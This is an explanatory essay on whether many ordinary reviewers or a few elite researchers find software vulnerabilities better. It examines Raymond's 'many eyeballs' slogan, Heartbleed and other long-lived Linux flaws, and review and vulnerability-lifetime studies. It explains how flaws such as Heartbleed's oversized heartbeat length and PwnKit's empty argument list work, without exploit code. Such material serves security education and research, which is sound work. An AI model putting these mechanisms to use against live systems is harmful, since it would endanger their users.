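# Crowds versus elite researchers in software vulnerability discovery

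## What does "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" claim?

Software vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in programs that an attacker could use against the people who rely on them. Some searchers are far better at it than others, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether many ordinary searchers can match one exceptional one. Much of that disagreement has been about the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which the programmer Eric Raymond coined in the late 1990s and which its admirers and critics often interpret differently.

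A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a bug that an attacker can use to break a system's security, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. The crowd here means many searchers of ordinary or mixed skill who mostly work separately. An elite researcher is one of the few who find far more flaws, or far harder ones, than the rest.

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and that another program translates into instructions for the machine. A single missing character can open a security hole, according to InformIT's *The Ethics of Free Software*. Companies that sell closed software generally show the source code only to their own staff. Open-source projects publish it, so anyone may read it, change it and send corrections back. Code review means reading someone else's source code to catch mistakes.

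### Raymond's rule

The slogan comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay in which Raymond drew lessons from Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds started and volunteers across the internet helped build, and from fetchmail, an email program that Raymond ran in the same way. He contrasted a "cathedral" style of development, in which a small group works on a program for months and releases it rarely, with a "bazaar" style, in which the project releases new versions constantly (Torvalds sometimes put out more than one a day) and treats its users as fellow developers. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond wrote that cathedral builders expect bugs to be deep, so that finding them takes long scrutiny by a dedicated few, while bazaar builders expect bugs to become shallow once a thousand eager co-developers work on each release.

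"Given enough eyeballs" is the informal version of a longer rule in the same chapter, which Raymond named Linus's Law. With enough beta-testers (people who try unfinished versions) and co-developers, he wrote, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone."

The short version of Raymond's rule changes "almost every problem" to "all bugs" and drops the word "quickly". "Eyeballs" also suggests people reading code, whereas Raymond was writing about people who run a program as well as people who work on it. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) makes the same point and adds that nothing in the longer rule limits it to open-source software. "Shallow" describes how easily somebody can diagnose and repair a bug, so a program can have many bugs even if all of them are shallow.

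Raymond first wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who understands and fixes a problem is usually not the person who first identifies it, and said that "finding it is the bigger challenge." Raymond accepted the correction. His law therefore describes a division of labour in which a large group finds problems and somebody else, perhaps a single expert, works out how to fix them. It does not require any member of the crowd to be as good as an expert.

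Raymond argued that adding people helps with debugging because bug hunters do not need to talk to each other. Software managers had long believed that adding people hurts, based on Brooks's Law, which says that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If everyone on a project must talk to everyone else, N people have N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, which comes to 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Bug hunters instead report to a core of perhaps one to three developers, and only the core bears the full burden of coordination. Two hunters may waste effort on the same bug, but Raymond thought this rarely mattered in practice, because frequent releases spread each fix before many people had duplicated the work.

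He also appealed to what he called the Delphi effect, the finding that the average opinion of many equally expert observers is more reliable than the opinion of one of them picked at random. This is weaker support than it looks, because the finding doesn't compare the group with its best member or with an outside expert. Bug hunters also don't average their opinions, since one correct find is enough even if everyone else finds nothing.

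In a section of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that he wrote three years after the original paper, Raymond (2002) compared the importance of numbers and skill in tracing bugs. He expected skill and familiarity with the code to matter a lot for simple bugs that anyone can reproduce. A complex bug, however, may produce many different symptoms, with many trails leading back to the mistake, and which trail a person can follow depends on accidents of that person's computer and habits. For these bugs he expected luck to dominate, so that many people tracing in parallel would beat a few people tracing one trail after another, "even if the few have a much higher average skill level."

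The essay's boldest claim about crowds and experts is that crowds have the advantage on hard bugs, which is counterintuitive. Raymond argued for this but provided no measurements. Whether it holds depends on what makes a bug hard. A larger crowd helps if the difficulty is finding the right approach, because more people make more attempts, but those extra attempts may add nothing if the bug requires expertise that only a few people have.

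### Three readings of the slogan

The most common reading is that more people looking at code will find more bugs. This leads easily to the view that open-source software must be safer than closed software, because more people can look at it. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* sets out this view, and eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* (2018) describes it as a doctrine that some people had held for nearly two decades. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that the notion of open source as inherently more secure needed squashing.

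For the step to work, extra searchers must find extra flaws, and publishing the code must attract extra searchers. Evidence against the first condition would be a count of distinct flaws that stops rising as searchers join, in code where somebody later finds more. Robert Glass argued in a book on software engineering that finds do not rise in proportion to the number of reviewers, and that reviewers beyond the first two to four uncover bugs at a much lower rate. Evidence against the second condition would be public code that hardly anyone reads. Shawn Hernan, a Microsoft program manager, argued in 2010 that this was normal. *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, by root777, reports that he looked at two programmes for auditing open-source code, concluded that the vast numbers of eyeballs "apparently do not exist", and added that most people outside a project's core lack the skill to debug it. Microsoft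 sold closed software, so Hernan was hardly a neutral party. But the developer Krzysztof Kowalczyk made much the same complaint about open-source projects in general in *Bugs and eyeballs*, and thought that even the most famous ones were short of developers.

On another reading, which is closer to Raymond's own explanation, a crowd's advantage comes from its variety. He wrote that each new user strains a program in a slightly different way and each co-developer brings different tools and habits, so a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom a given bug is easy. Searchers are complementary when they find different flaws, so that adding one raises the total. A hundred people with the same training and tools may be barely complementary.

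One could test this reading by having a mixed group and an equally large group of similar people search the same code. If the mixed group's finds overlapped just as much, and it found no more distinct flaws in total, variety would not be helping. The comparison has to hold skill constant, which is not easy. Otherwise, a mixed group that happens to contain one outstanding researcher will seem to benefit from its diversity when it merely has a better member. Variety also helps only if the members are competent enough. Kowalczyk remarked that no number of accountants will find a bug in his code, because accountants do not understand code. Raymond's partial answer was that contributors to an open-source project select themselves. They have cared enough to use the program, learn how it works and attempt a repair, so they are nothing like a random sample of the public.

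The third reading takes "all" literally, to mean that every bug will eventually be found. It is the least useful of the three because almost nothing could count against it. If someone discovers a flaw that has been in public code for ten years, the discovery is a success on this reading. A flaw that nobody has found yet can't be cited as a counterexample. The ten-year delay begins to look like a failure only when Raymond's missing word "quickly" is restored.

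### Can the slogan be wrong?

Programmers usually credit Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel programming language, with the best-known logical objection to the slogan, that nothing can falsify it. Whenever a bug goes unfound, the slogan's defenders can reply that there were not enough eyeballs. The evidence for this attribution is thin. In a Slashdot discussion of jfruh's *2014: The Year We Learned How Vulnerable Third-Party Code Libraries Are*, a commenter recalled hearing Meyer call the slogan unscientific for this reason in a keynote at a software engineering conference long before. Meyer was more generous in his March 2000 article on the ethics of free software, which kwag (2004) reposted on a web forum in *BSD vs. Gpl*. He accepted that users of open-source programs benefit when many people can examine the code, and called this reasoning "largely correct" for some of the major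 products.

The objection is fair, whoever made it first. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* reaches a similar point from the other direction. Raymond's statement is conditional on enough eyes, so at first sight it isn't disproved even by Heartbleed, a severe flaw that was in a popular open-source encryption library for two years. People do defend the law in the way Meyer predicted. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked in a talk why damaging flaws kept surfacing in open-source code if the law was true. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes his answer: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

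Zemlin may well have been right that too few people looked, even if the explanation is convenient. But the missed flaw cannot be the only evidence for it. Someone would have to measure separately how much people looked, for example by asking how many had read the file and for how many hours. With that measurement and a deadline for finding bugs set in advance, the "enough eyeballs" claim could be shown to be false.

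Raymond proposed his own test of the law. He argued that if it were false, a system as complex as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), with so many people working on it, should at some point have collapsed from undiscovered deep bugs. It had not, and Linux machines ran for months or years without a restart.

This was at least a prediction that could have been wrong, but it does little to show that the crowd deserves the credit. Earlier in the same chapter, Raymond calls Torvalds a genius of engineering with "a sixth sense for avoiding bugs". Linux had both an exceptional developer and a large crowd, so its success doesn't show which mattered more. Long running times are also evidence about crashes rather than security, since a computer can run for years without a fault while carrying a vulnerability that nobody has exploited.

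Meyer's objection is strongest against the literal reading, that every bug is eventually found, and much weaker against comparative claims. A study can test whether fifty ordinary reviewers find more flaws in a program than one elite researcher, provided it gives both the same code and the same amount of time and counts their results the same way.

### Why security flaws differ from ordinary bugs

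In Raymond's account, debugging starts when a user notices a symptom, such as a menu showing the wrong text or a program freezing, and the cause is then traced. John D. Cook's *Shallow bugs versus reported bugs* treats the noticing as a separate principle, that with enough users, someone will run into every bug and report it, whether or not anybody reads the code. Both this principle and Raymond's favour a popular program when the bug is ordinary.

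A vulnerability often has no symptom in ordinary use. For example, a program that opens picture files might trust the width recorded in each file. Cameras and drawing programs write the correct width, so millions of people can open pictures for years and see nothing wrong. Then an attacker makes a file with a false width, and the program copies too much data into too small a space, overwriting memory that controls what it does next. Those millions of users could easily have noticed a garbled menu, but they had almost no chance of noticing this flaw. The crowd that matters for security is therefore the much smaller number of people who look for vulnerabilities on purpose.

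Ways to look for flaws deliberately include code review and fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might produce the picture with the false width by chance. The flaw would then have a visible symptom, like the bugs Raymond had in mind. Fuzzing is much less effective at finding flaws that cause no crash, such as one that makes a website show one customer another customer's invoices.

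Existing approaches to finding vulnerabilities still depend on human expertise and intervention throughout the search, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports using AI agents, which can make a series of decisions on their own, to look for vulnerabilities in targets from the Linux kernel to web applications. Raymond's longer rule never required anyone to read code by eye, so such agents could count towards "enough eyeballs" just as people do.

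After finding suspicious code, a searcher has to confirm the flaw, usually by making the program misbehave on demand, because many suspicions turn out to be false. An attacker then builds an exploit, while a defender writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Users still have to install the patch to be safe. Raymond's argument for having many searchers fits the finding step best, since searchers can work without consulting each other. Confirming and patching fall mostly to a project's few core developers, and a larger crowd gives them more reports to get through.

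People who find vulnerabilities, unlike people who find a garbled menu, also have a reason to keep quiet. Criminals and governments will pay for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had zero days to fix. In September 2014 a reader of the blog Errata Security (2014) used this point to defend the many-eyes theory against a claim that events had disproven it. The reader argued that if attackers were already using the flaw, some of the many eyes had found it and chosen to exploit it, and that the theory concerns only finding. This argument defends the slogan but not Raymond's longer rule, which includes the fix.

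It is hard to know how often people find bugs without reporting them. One commenter in the Slashdot discussion wrote that he had asked for a show of hands at his local chapter of OWASP, a web security organisation, and that over half of those present had sold a bug to a buyer who would not report it to be fixed. This is only one anecdote, but public records include only the vulnerabilities that were reported, and a crowd may have found many more.

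## Why did Heartbleed stay hidden in public code for two years?

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's websites ran in 2014. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and it sat in published source code for more than two years. The mistake was small and of a well-known kind, which is why both those who agree with Raymond and those who don't cite it.

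### A missing comparison

Browsers and websites protect their traffic with TLS (still often called SSL, after its older version), a set of rules for exchanging encrypted messages. The heartbeat extension to TLS keeps an idle connection open. One side sends a short message, and the other sends the same content back to show that it is still there.

A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes for the length of the content (the payload), the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. If a browser sends the word "ping", the stated length is 4 and the message takes up 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes. The server copies 4 bytes from its memory, starting where the payload begins, and returns them.

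An attacker sends the same 23 bytes but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. A vulnerable server copies 65,535 bytes, starting from the "p" of "ping". The first 4 are the attacker's own word and the next 16 are padding. The other 65,515 are whatever was next to them in the server's memory. Programmers call this a buffer over-read.

One request therefore leaks up to 64 KB, and the attacker can send as many as they like. *The Heartbleed Bug*, the Finnish security firm Codenomicon's website about the flaw, warns that an attack needs no login and leaves no trace in the server's logs. Attackers cannot choose which part of the memory they get, so they may need many requests to find something useful. After the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare challenged the public to steal the private key (the secret that proves a website's identity) from a test server.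 One researcher needed 2.5 million requests and another 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

Kaminsky (2014), a well-known security researcher, quoted the crucial line of the fix, which adds 1 + 2 + the stated payload length + 16 and checks whether the total exceeds the length of the record that actually arrived. For the legitimate "ping" message, the total and the record length are both 23. For the attacker's version, the total is 65,554, so the server drops the message. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), which set out the heartbeat standard, already required receivers to ignore such messages. Seggelmann was also the programmer who left the check out of OpenSSL.

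### The author and the reviewer

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student and unpaid OpenSSL contributor, wrote the heartbeat code. Stephen Henson, one of the project's four core developers, reviewed it and added it to the shared source on 31 December 2011. Henson's (2011) log entry lists Seggelmann as the submitter and "steve" as the reviewer. OpenSSL 1.0.1, the first release to contain the code, came out on 14 March 2012.

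Seggelmann later said that he and the reviewer had both overlooked a necessary check. The Register concluded in *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) that perhaps only these two had studied the faulty code before companies built it into their products. Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and "no one took the time to review the code after its release." That is hard to prove because reading public code leaves no record, but nobody has come forward to say that they read the heartbeat code in those two years and thought it was fine.

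OpenSSL was short of people. The library had 429,699 lines of code, and Henson was the only member of the team without another job. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, described its finances in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, an April 2014 essay reposted by Zeus News. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Most of the income came from consulting at $250 an hour, and annual revenue had never reached $1 million. Customers almost always paid for specific features, so their money did not cover code review.

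Marquess also said that the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was working on, because none of the few qualified developers had time. The shortage was therefore partly one of skilled people, which more small donations would not have fixed. After the disclosure, roughly two hundred people donated a total of about $9,000.

However, his essay also gives evidence against the view that nobody looked. He pointed out that security researchers around the world had examined OpenSSL "with a fine tooth comb", as their academic papers and reports of other flaws showed, and that any of them would have been proud to find Heartbleed. Both accounts may be true, because researchers could have studied the library's encryption closely for years without opening the file that handled a minor new feature.

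### What the tools missed

Programs that search code for mistakes should have been able to make up for the lack of readers, since over-reads are among the mistakes they look for. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), David Wheeler, a specialist in secure software, asked why these programs had missed Heartbleed.

 

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. Three commercial ones, Coverity, Klocwork and GrammaTech's CodeSonar, would not have reported Heartbleed in their normal configurations. To run quickly and limit false reports, such tools rely on rules of thumb that can miss flaws. Wheeler blamed OpenSSL's complexity above all, because its code passes data through so many indirect steps that the tools lost track of it. CodeSonar could trace data all the way from the network, but this was too slow in practice. When GrammaTech's engineers turned on this tracing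 for the relevant part of the code, CodeSonar found the flaw, but Wheeler did not count this as a detection because it depended on knowing where to look.

He did find one exception, a free research tool called CQual++. After the disclosure, someone at a government laboratory told its developer that it had detected Heartbleed where commercial tools had failed, but that it was a bit difficult to run and interpret. Apparently nobody had run it on OpenSSL before the disclosure.

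Ordinary fuzzing missed Heartbleed for a different reason. It relies on crashes to reveal bugs, and although a program that writes past the end of a buffer often corrupts data and crashes, one that reads past the end usually keeps running. Fuzzers could have sent OpenSSL the malicious heartbeat and recorded nothing wrong.

The remedy was to run the fuzzer with a checker that stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. One such checker, AddressSanitizer, came out in 2012, the same year as the vulnerable release. In July 2014 Christopher Celi of NIST, the US standards agency, ran a vulnerable OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer and sent it a malicious heartbeat. The program halted with an error about a read of 65,535 bytes. That test shows only that the checker detects the attack when someone supplies it. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined AddressSanitizer with a fuzzer called american fuzzy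 lop, which found Heartbleed by itself in six hours on modest hardware. Böck cautioned that when the flaw came to light, the fuzzer was barely known and awkward to combine with the checker.

Theo de Raadt, who founded the OpenBSD operating system, blamed the decision to have OpenSSL recycle memory through its own system for speed. According to Datamation, this bypassed protections that operating systems had added against this sort of mistake. Wheeler at first believed that it would also have kept checkers like AddressSanitizer from detecting the bug. He changed his mind after inspecting the code, and remarked that the difficulty of working out what it did was a sign of too much complexity.

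Ordinary testing was also poorly suited to finding Heartbleed. Developers mostly write tests to check that correct input gives correct output, and the faulty code handled correct input properly. Tools that measure how much of a program its tests exercise would not have helped either, because they flag lines that no test has run, and Heartbleed was caused by a missing line. Raymond discussed the bug with Wheeler and argued that enough conventional testing can bring a program close to never failing. Wheeler agreed about ordinary defects but thought that security requires tests with deliberately wrong input. A test that stated a false length would have found Heartbleed at once.

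### Two finds in two weeks

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw around 21 March 2014 by reading the code, and reported it to the OpenSSL project on 1 April. He described the work in his first interview on the subject, the Risky Business podcast episode *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*. *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) quotes him as saying he was "doing laborious auditing of OpenSSL", line by line.

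Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed on 2 or 3 April (accounts differ) without knowing about Mehta's discovery. They were improving Safeguard, a feature of the firm's fuzzing product that looks for leaked data and failed security checks as well as crashes. In International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*, Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, said the flaw had lasted because testing encryption software by hand takes so much work.

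Heartbleed went unreported for two years, then was found twice, independently, within a fortnight. *Heartbleed* (Sovanto, 2014), a set of slides from Finland's national cyber security centre, which handled Codenomicon's report, attributes the timing to news of serious flaws in two other TLS programs, Apple's in February and GnuTLS in March. That news led several researchers to look for more. Mehta gave the same reason for his audit. He and Codenomicon used different methods, but the same news prompted both searches.

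The second report also sped up the disclosure. OpenSSL's developers already suspected that someone had leaked Mehta's discovery. On 7 April the Finnish centre sent them a detailed report at 18.19 local time, and by about 21.00 they had decided that waiting was too risky and disclosed the bug. That was 754 days after the release of OpenSSL 1.0.1.

Someone else may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. According to Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014), Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who claimed that the US National Security Agency had known about it. The US government denied this, and Mehta thought it unlikely. Researchers who searched recordings from four large networks found no Heartbleed attacks before 7 April. This is good evidence against widespread scanning, but it can't rule out a few careful attacks on chosen targets.

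### Three older flaws

Heartbleed was young compared with some flaws found in the following years. Shellshock, for example, was a flaw in code from 1989 in bash, a program that runs typed commands on most Linux machines. Bash can receive functions through environment variables, which are named text values that one program passes to another, but it also ran any commands that came after the function. Some web servers put text from a visitor's request in environment variables, so a stranger could send commands that the server would run. Such web servers didn't exist when the code was written, and the feature was harmless until outsiders could supply the text.

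Stéphane Chazelas, an open-source developer, reported Shellshock in September 2014. He had been thinking about how remote login programs pass along environment variables from strangers, which seemed unwise to him, and this led him to bash's handling of functions. He has said that he did not find the bug by reading bash's code. Within days of the disclosure, other researchers had found more flaws in the same feature.

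The other two flaws gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Sudo lets approved users run commands as the administrator. From July 2011, if an argument ended in a single backslash, sudo could read past the end of the text and keep copying into a space that was too small. Normal use did not trigger this because another part of the program first adds a second backslash. Starting sudo under its alternative name, sudoedit, with a particular option skipped that step. A fuzzer that only feeds files to a program would never have run sudo this way.

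PwnKit was a flaw in pkexec, a similar tool, and had been present since the tool's first version in May 2009. Every program receives a list of arguments that normally begins with its own name. If an attacker started pkexec with an empty list, it read and then overwrote the next item in memory, the first environment variable. The attacker could use this to restore a dangerous setting that the operating system had removed for safety.

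The security company Qualys found both, apparently by auditing the source, since its advisories trace each mistake through the code.

| Flaw | Entered the code | Reported to developers | Finder and method | Likely reason it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | December 2011 | April 2014 | Neel Mehta, reading code; Codenomicon, modified fuzzing | One reviewer missed it, then hardly anyone looked |
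| Shellshock | 1989 | September 2014 | Stéphane Chazelas, reasoning about risky behaviour | Hardly anyone looked at the feature as a security risk |
| Sudo heap overflow | July 2011 | January 2021 | Qualys, apparently code audit | Skilled people looked at sudo and missed it |
| PwnKit | May 2009 | November 2021 | Qualys, apparently code audit | Someone noticed the mistake but could not see how to exploit it |

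The last column is a judgement, and the evidence for it is uneven. The evidence is strongest for sudo, because experienced researchers were definitely reading that program in the intervening years. Qualys itself reported a different flaw in it in 2017, and Joe Vennix of Apple found two more that became public in October 2019 and January 2020. Neither reported the backslash problem at the time.

PwnKit comes closest to being a bug that survived for lack of skill. In 2013 the programmer Ryan Mallon wrote a blog post about programs that mishandle an empty argument list, including pkexec, but he found no way to exploit the flaw in pkexec. Under Raymond's law, one person can notice a problem and another can understand it, but the second person has to hear about it. Eight years passed before someone with the right expertise examined the same flaw.

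These four flaws are famous because they were serious and old, so they cannot show how long a typical flaw lasts. Estimating that requires data on many flaws across many projects.

### Did Heartbleed refute Raymond?

CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* (2014) argued that Heartbleed proved that code available for inspection is not necessarily inspected. Mamoon Yunus, the head of a security company, told the magazine that when makers of network equipment built OpenSSL into their products, "Everyone assumed other eyeballs were looking at it." Popular code may therefore have fewer careful readers than its popularity suggests, because each user can see that many others use it and may assume that they have checked it. Coding Horror called the flaw a turning point for Linus's Law.

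Marquess gave the usual reply, telling Communications of the ACM that the adage was valid but that the key part was "enough eyes", since visible code is no help if nobody has the time or inclination to look at it. Zemlin gave the same answer. Some evidence besides the missed flaw itself supports it for Heartbleed, namely one full-time developer, one known reviewer and customers who did not pay for review. The timing also supports it, because a few people found the flaw within weeks once the news from Apple and GnuTLS led them to look at TLS code.

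A few experts found Heartbleed, not a crowd. Kaminsky called Mehta one of the smartest people in the field, and complained that it should not take "absolute heroism" to notice an unchecked length. Codenomicon's engineers tested security software for a living. Meshed Insights' *Heartbleed and lessons learned* (2014) defended Raymond's idea about many eyes, provided that the eyes are looking and "understand what they see". That condition is sensible, but accepting it means agreeing with much of what the critics say, because few people understand encryption code.

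The reply works well for Heartbleed and fairly well for Shellshock, where attention to one neglected feature quickly revealed more flaws. It is much weaker for sudo, where experts were looking at the code, and for PwnKit, where somebody noticed the mistake. All four cases support the critics' claim that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws promptly. But they don't show that a large crowd would have failed, because there is no evidence that one searched the relevant code in any of them.

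In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used open-source tool curl, proposed a weaker version of Linus's law, "eventually, bugs are found". This usually happens when someone runs into a problem and is annoyed enough to trace it. Heartbleed caused no problems that ordinary users would notice, and Stenberg's version offers little reassurance to people who depend on the software before a bug is found.

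### What the money bought

Zemlin's Linux Foundation responded to the shortage of reviewers by announcing the Core Infrastructure Initiative in April 2014 to fund several projects. By June, companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook had pledged about $4 million over three years. According to OpenSSL (2023), OpenSSL's share paid for two people to work full time for three years and for a security audit.

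It is easier to establish what this money paid for than which flaws it helped find. Wheeler judged that conditions at OpenSSL had improved since the investment, but *Using Conway's Law for good* (2025) reported that after the three years of funding "the problem remained" of how to sustain a complicated and critical open-source project. No published tally seems to separate the flaws that the paid developers and auditors found from those that volunteers and outsiders reported, and Heartbleed's fame brought OpenSSL many more outside readers at the same time.

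TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program whose source had been public for ten years, is a cleaner test. Donors gave about $60,000 for a professional audit. The first report covered only the startup code and Windows driver, and it listed 11 vulnerabilities. The auditors rated none of them as highly severe, but a small paid team had quickly found flaws that had not come to light in ten years of public access.

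In June 2014, OpenSSL disclosed one of the most important flaws found in its code after Heartbleed, which let an attacker positioned between two computers weaken their encryption. It had been there since the first release in 1998. Masashi Kikuchi, a Japanese researcher, found it independently of the fund while using software for checking mathematical proofs to study how TLS should work. He thought it had survived for 16 years because too few reviewers had experience writing TLS software.

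## Do more reviewers find more vulnerabilities?

Nobody knows how many people read the code that contained Heartbleed, so the case can't show what more readers would have achieved. A better test is to give many reviewers the same program, with known flaws in it, and count the flaws each one finds.

### Thirty reviewers and seven flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a password change. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a site's database through a field meant for ordinary text.

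None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. The researchers had hired them to look, and there was not much code to read, so Zemlin's explanation for long-hidden flaws, that the eyeballs weren't really looking, does not explain this result.

With a result like this, a group could do better than its best member, but how much better depends on how much the members' findings overlap. If two reviewers each find four of the seven flaws, together they find all seven if they have only one in common, but only four if they found the same ones. Adding reviewers doesn't help with a flaw that none of them can recognise.

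More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or more effective, so CVs may be a poor guide to choosing reviewers. Skill could still matter, because years of work may be a poor measure of skill at finding vulnerabilities. The experiment did not compare the hired developers with elite researchers, so it provides little evidence about whether thirty ordinary reviewers could match one outstanding one.

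Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in ability may therefore be a difference in willingness to report a suspicion. As the group grows, it can never find more than the seven real flaws in this application, but there is no limit on the number of false reports. If each of the 30 developers submitted two false reports and none overlapped, someone would have to check 60.

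Another experiment tested whether reviewers miss flaws because they lack the knowledge or because they aren't thinking about security. Developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the vulnerability found it after the researchers told them there was one. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. After the warning, 60 participants still could not find the flaw. How often participants reviewed code also made a difference, which suggests that practice at reviewing matters even if general experience does not.

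For reviewers who need only a warning to spot a flaw, a few words of instruction may help as much as adding several reviewers. Reviewers who can't see the flaw even after a warning don't help find it, however many there are.

### Where "two to four reviewers" comes from

Robert Glass's claim that reviewers beyond the first two to four add little comes from research on code inspections, the formal reviews that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. In an inspection, a team of typically about four people examines a design or a piece of code and meets to list its errors. Later researchers asked whether the meetings were worth holding and how much the results depended on each inspector's ability.

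That research covered all kinds of errors, not just security flaws. An inspector can find most errors by comparing the code with what it is supposed to do, but that is often not enough to reveal a vulnerability. Reviewers who are good at finding ordinary errors may therefore be poor at finding security flaws, and it is hard to say whether the useful number of security reviewers is lower or higher than four.

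Inspectors also tended to be colleagues working on the same project. They probably complemented one another less than the volunteers in Raymond's bazaar did, so the benefit of adding another inspector would have declined sooner.

Even for ordinary errors, Glass claims only that additional reviewers find new bugs at a low rate, so they may still find some. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. The first four reviewers find 50, 20, 10 and 5 new ones, and each reviewer after that finds one. A manager who pays reviewers by the hour would sensibly stop at four, with 85 bugs found. But if the remaining 15 include a vulnerability like Heartbleed, the eleventh reviewer may be worth far more than the second. Whether to stop depends on how much damage the remaining bugs could do.

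### Why counting developers is misleading

Experiments with hired reviewers are expensive, so other researchers have used the records that open-source projects already keep. Meneely and Williams (2009) did this for the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. They wanted to know whether Linus's Law still holds as a project grows, or whether the project eventually has "too many cooks in the kitchen".

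Meneely and Williams used version-control logs, which record who made each change to the code and when, to work out who was working with whom. From this they calculated measures of developer activity for the kernel's files, then compared the measures with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), had tested whether such measures could predict where the kernel's vulnerabilities would be.

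The 2009 research found a statistical association between developer activity and vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis on the PHP programming language and on Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, and added 18 months of newly discovered kernel vulnerabilities. They found the association in all three projects.

The association is much harder to interpret, because people who change a file also write code, and code contains mistakes. Suppose that every developer introduces one vulnerability per 1,000 lines. A file with 3,000 lines by three developers would have 3 vulnerabilities, and one with 30,000 lines by thirty developers would have 30, even though both groups are equally careful and nobody interferes with anyone else's work.

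Dividing by the number of lines would correct for file size but not for other differences between files. Files that many people edit may do more complicated work, be exposed to the internet, or change more often. A January 2022 study of vulnerability histories found that it took at least four changes on average to create a vulnerability, and that developers with heavy workloads made most of those changes. Overwork, rather than the number of developers, could therefore explain why files edited by many people have more vulnerabilities.

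Counts of known vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret, because they depend on both how many vulnerabilities a file has and how thoroughly people have searched it. A file that attracts more people should have more known vulnerabilities if Linus's Law is right, because more people find them, but also if the "too many cooks" theory is right, because more people create them. A simple count could therefore support either theory.

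In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined one part of this problem, whether more new code brings more vulnerabilities. For eight releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, they compared the number of new or altered lines with the number of vulnerabilities found in those lines within four years. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match, but with only eight releases it could easily have been due to chance.

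The kind of code seems to matter too. OpenBSD 2.4 had about 420,000 new or altered lines, and people found 14 vulnerabilities in them. Release 2.9 had more than five times as many, though renamed files inflated the count, and people found only four vulnerabilities in them. Release 2.4 introduced encryption software, including OpenSSL, and Ozment and Schechter suspected that this attracted more people looking for vulnerabilities.

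### How long do vulnerabilities survive?

Another way to test whether more reviewers help is to measure how quickly they find vulnerabilities. A vulnerability's lifetime is the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. If having many reviewers makes bugs easy to find, vulnerabilities in popular open-source software should have short lifetimes.

Stenberg measured this for curl in *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, using the project's own careful records. The 30 vulnerabilities reported by early 2015 had been in the code for an average of 2,100 days, or more than five and a half years, and each had survived about 30 releases. Stenberg thought they were all "pretty obvious once you spot them" and that a reviewer could understand any of them quickly. They were shallow in Raymond's sense, but still took years to find. Most of the finders had run into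 a problem first, as Stenberg's "eventually" version of Linus's law would suggest, although this was his impression from their reports and he had not asked them.

Few projects have records that good, so researchers doing larger studies have to estimate when each vulnerability began. They take the lines that the fix changed and use version control to find the previous change to each one. This can give the wrong date if somebody tidied up a line after the mistake was made, because the trace stops at the tidying. It also fails for a flaw like Heartbleed, where the mistake was a missing check and there is no faulty line to trace.

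*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first difficulty by averaging all the dates that the trace produces, giving more weight to changes that it leads to more often. If three lines trace back to January 2010 and one to January 2014, the estimate is January 2011, a quarter of the way between the two dates. The paper addresses the second difficulty by also tracing the lines immediately before and after any code that the fix added.

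They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers or other researchers had already identified. Estimates for single vulnerabilities were poor, and their errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. But errors in both directions mostly cancelled out, so the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. An older method, which uses the most recent of the traced changes, underestimated the average by 347 days.

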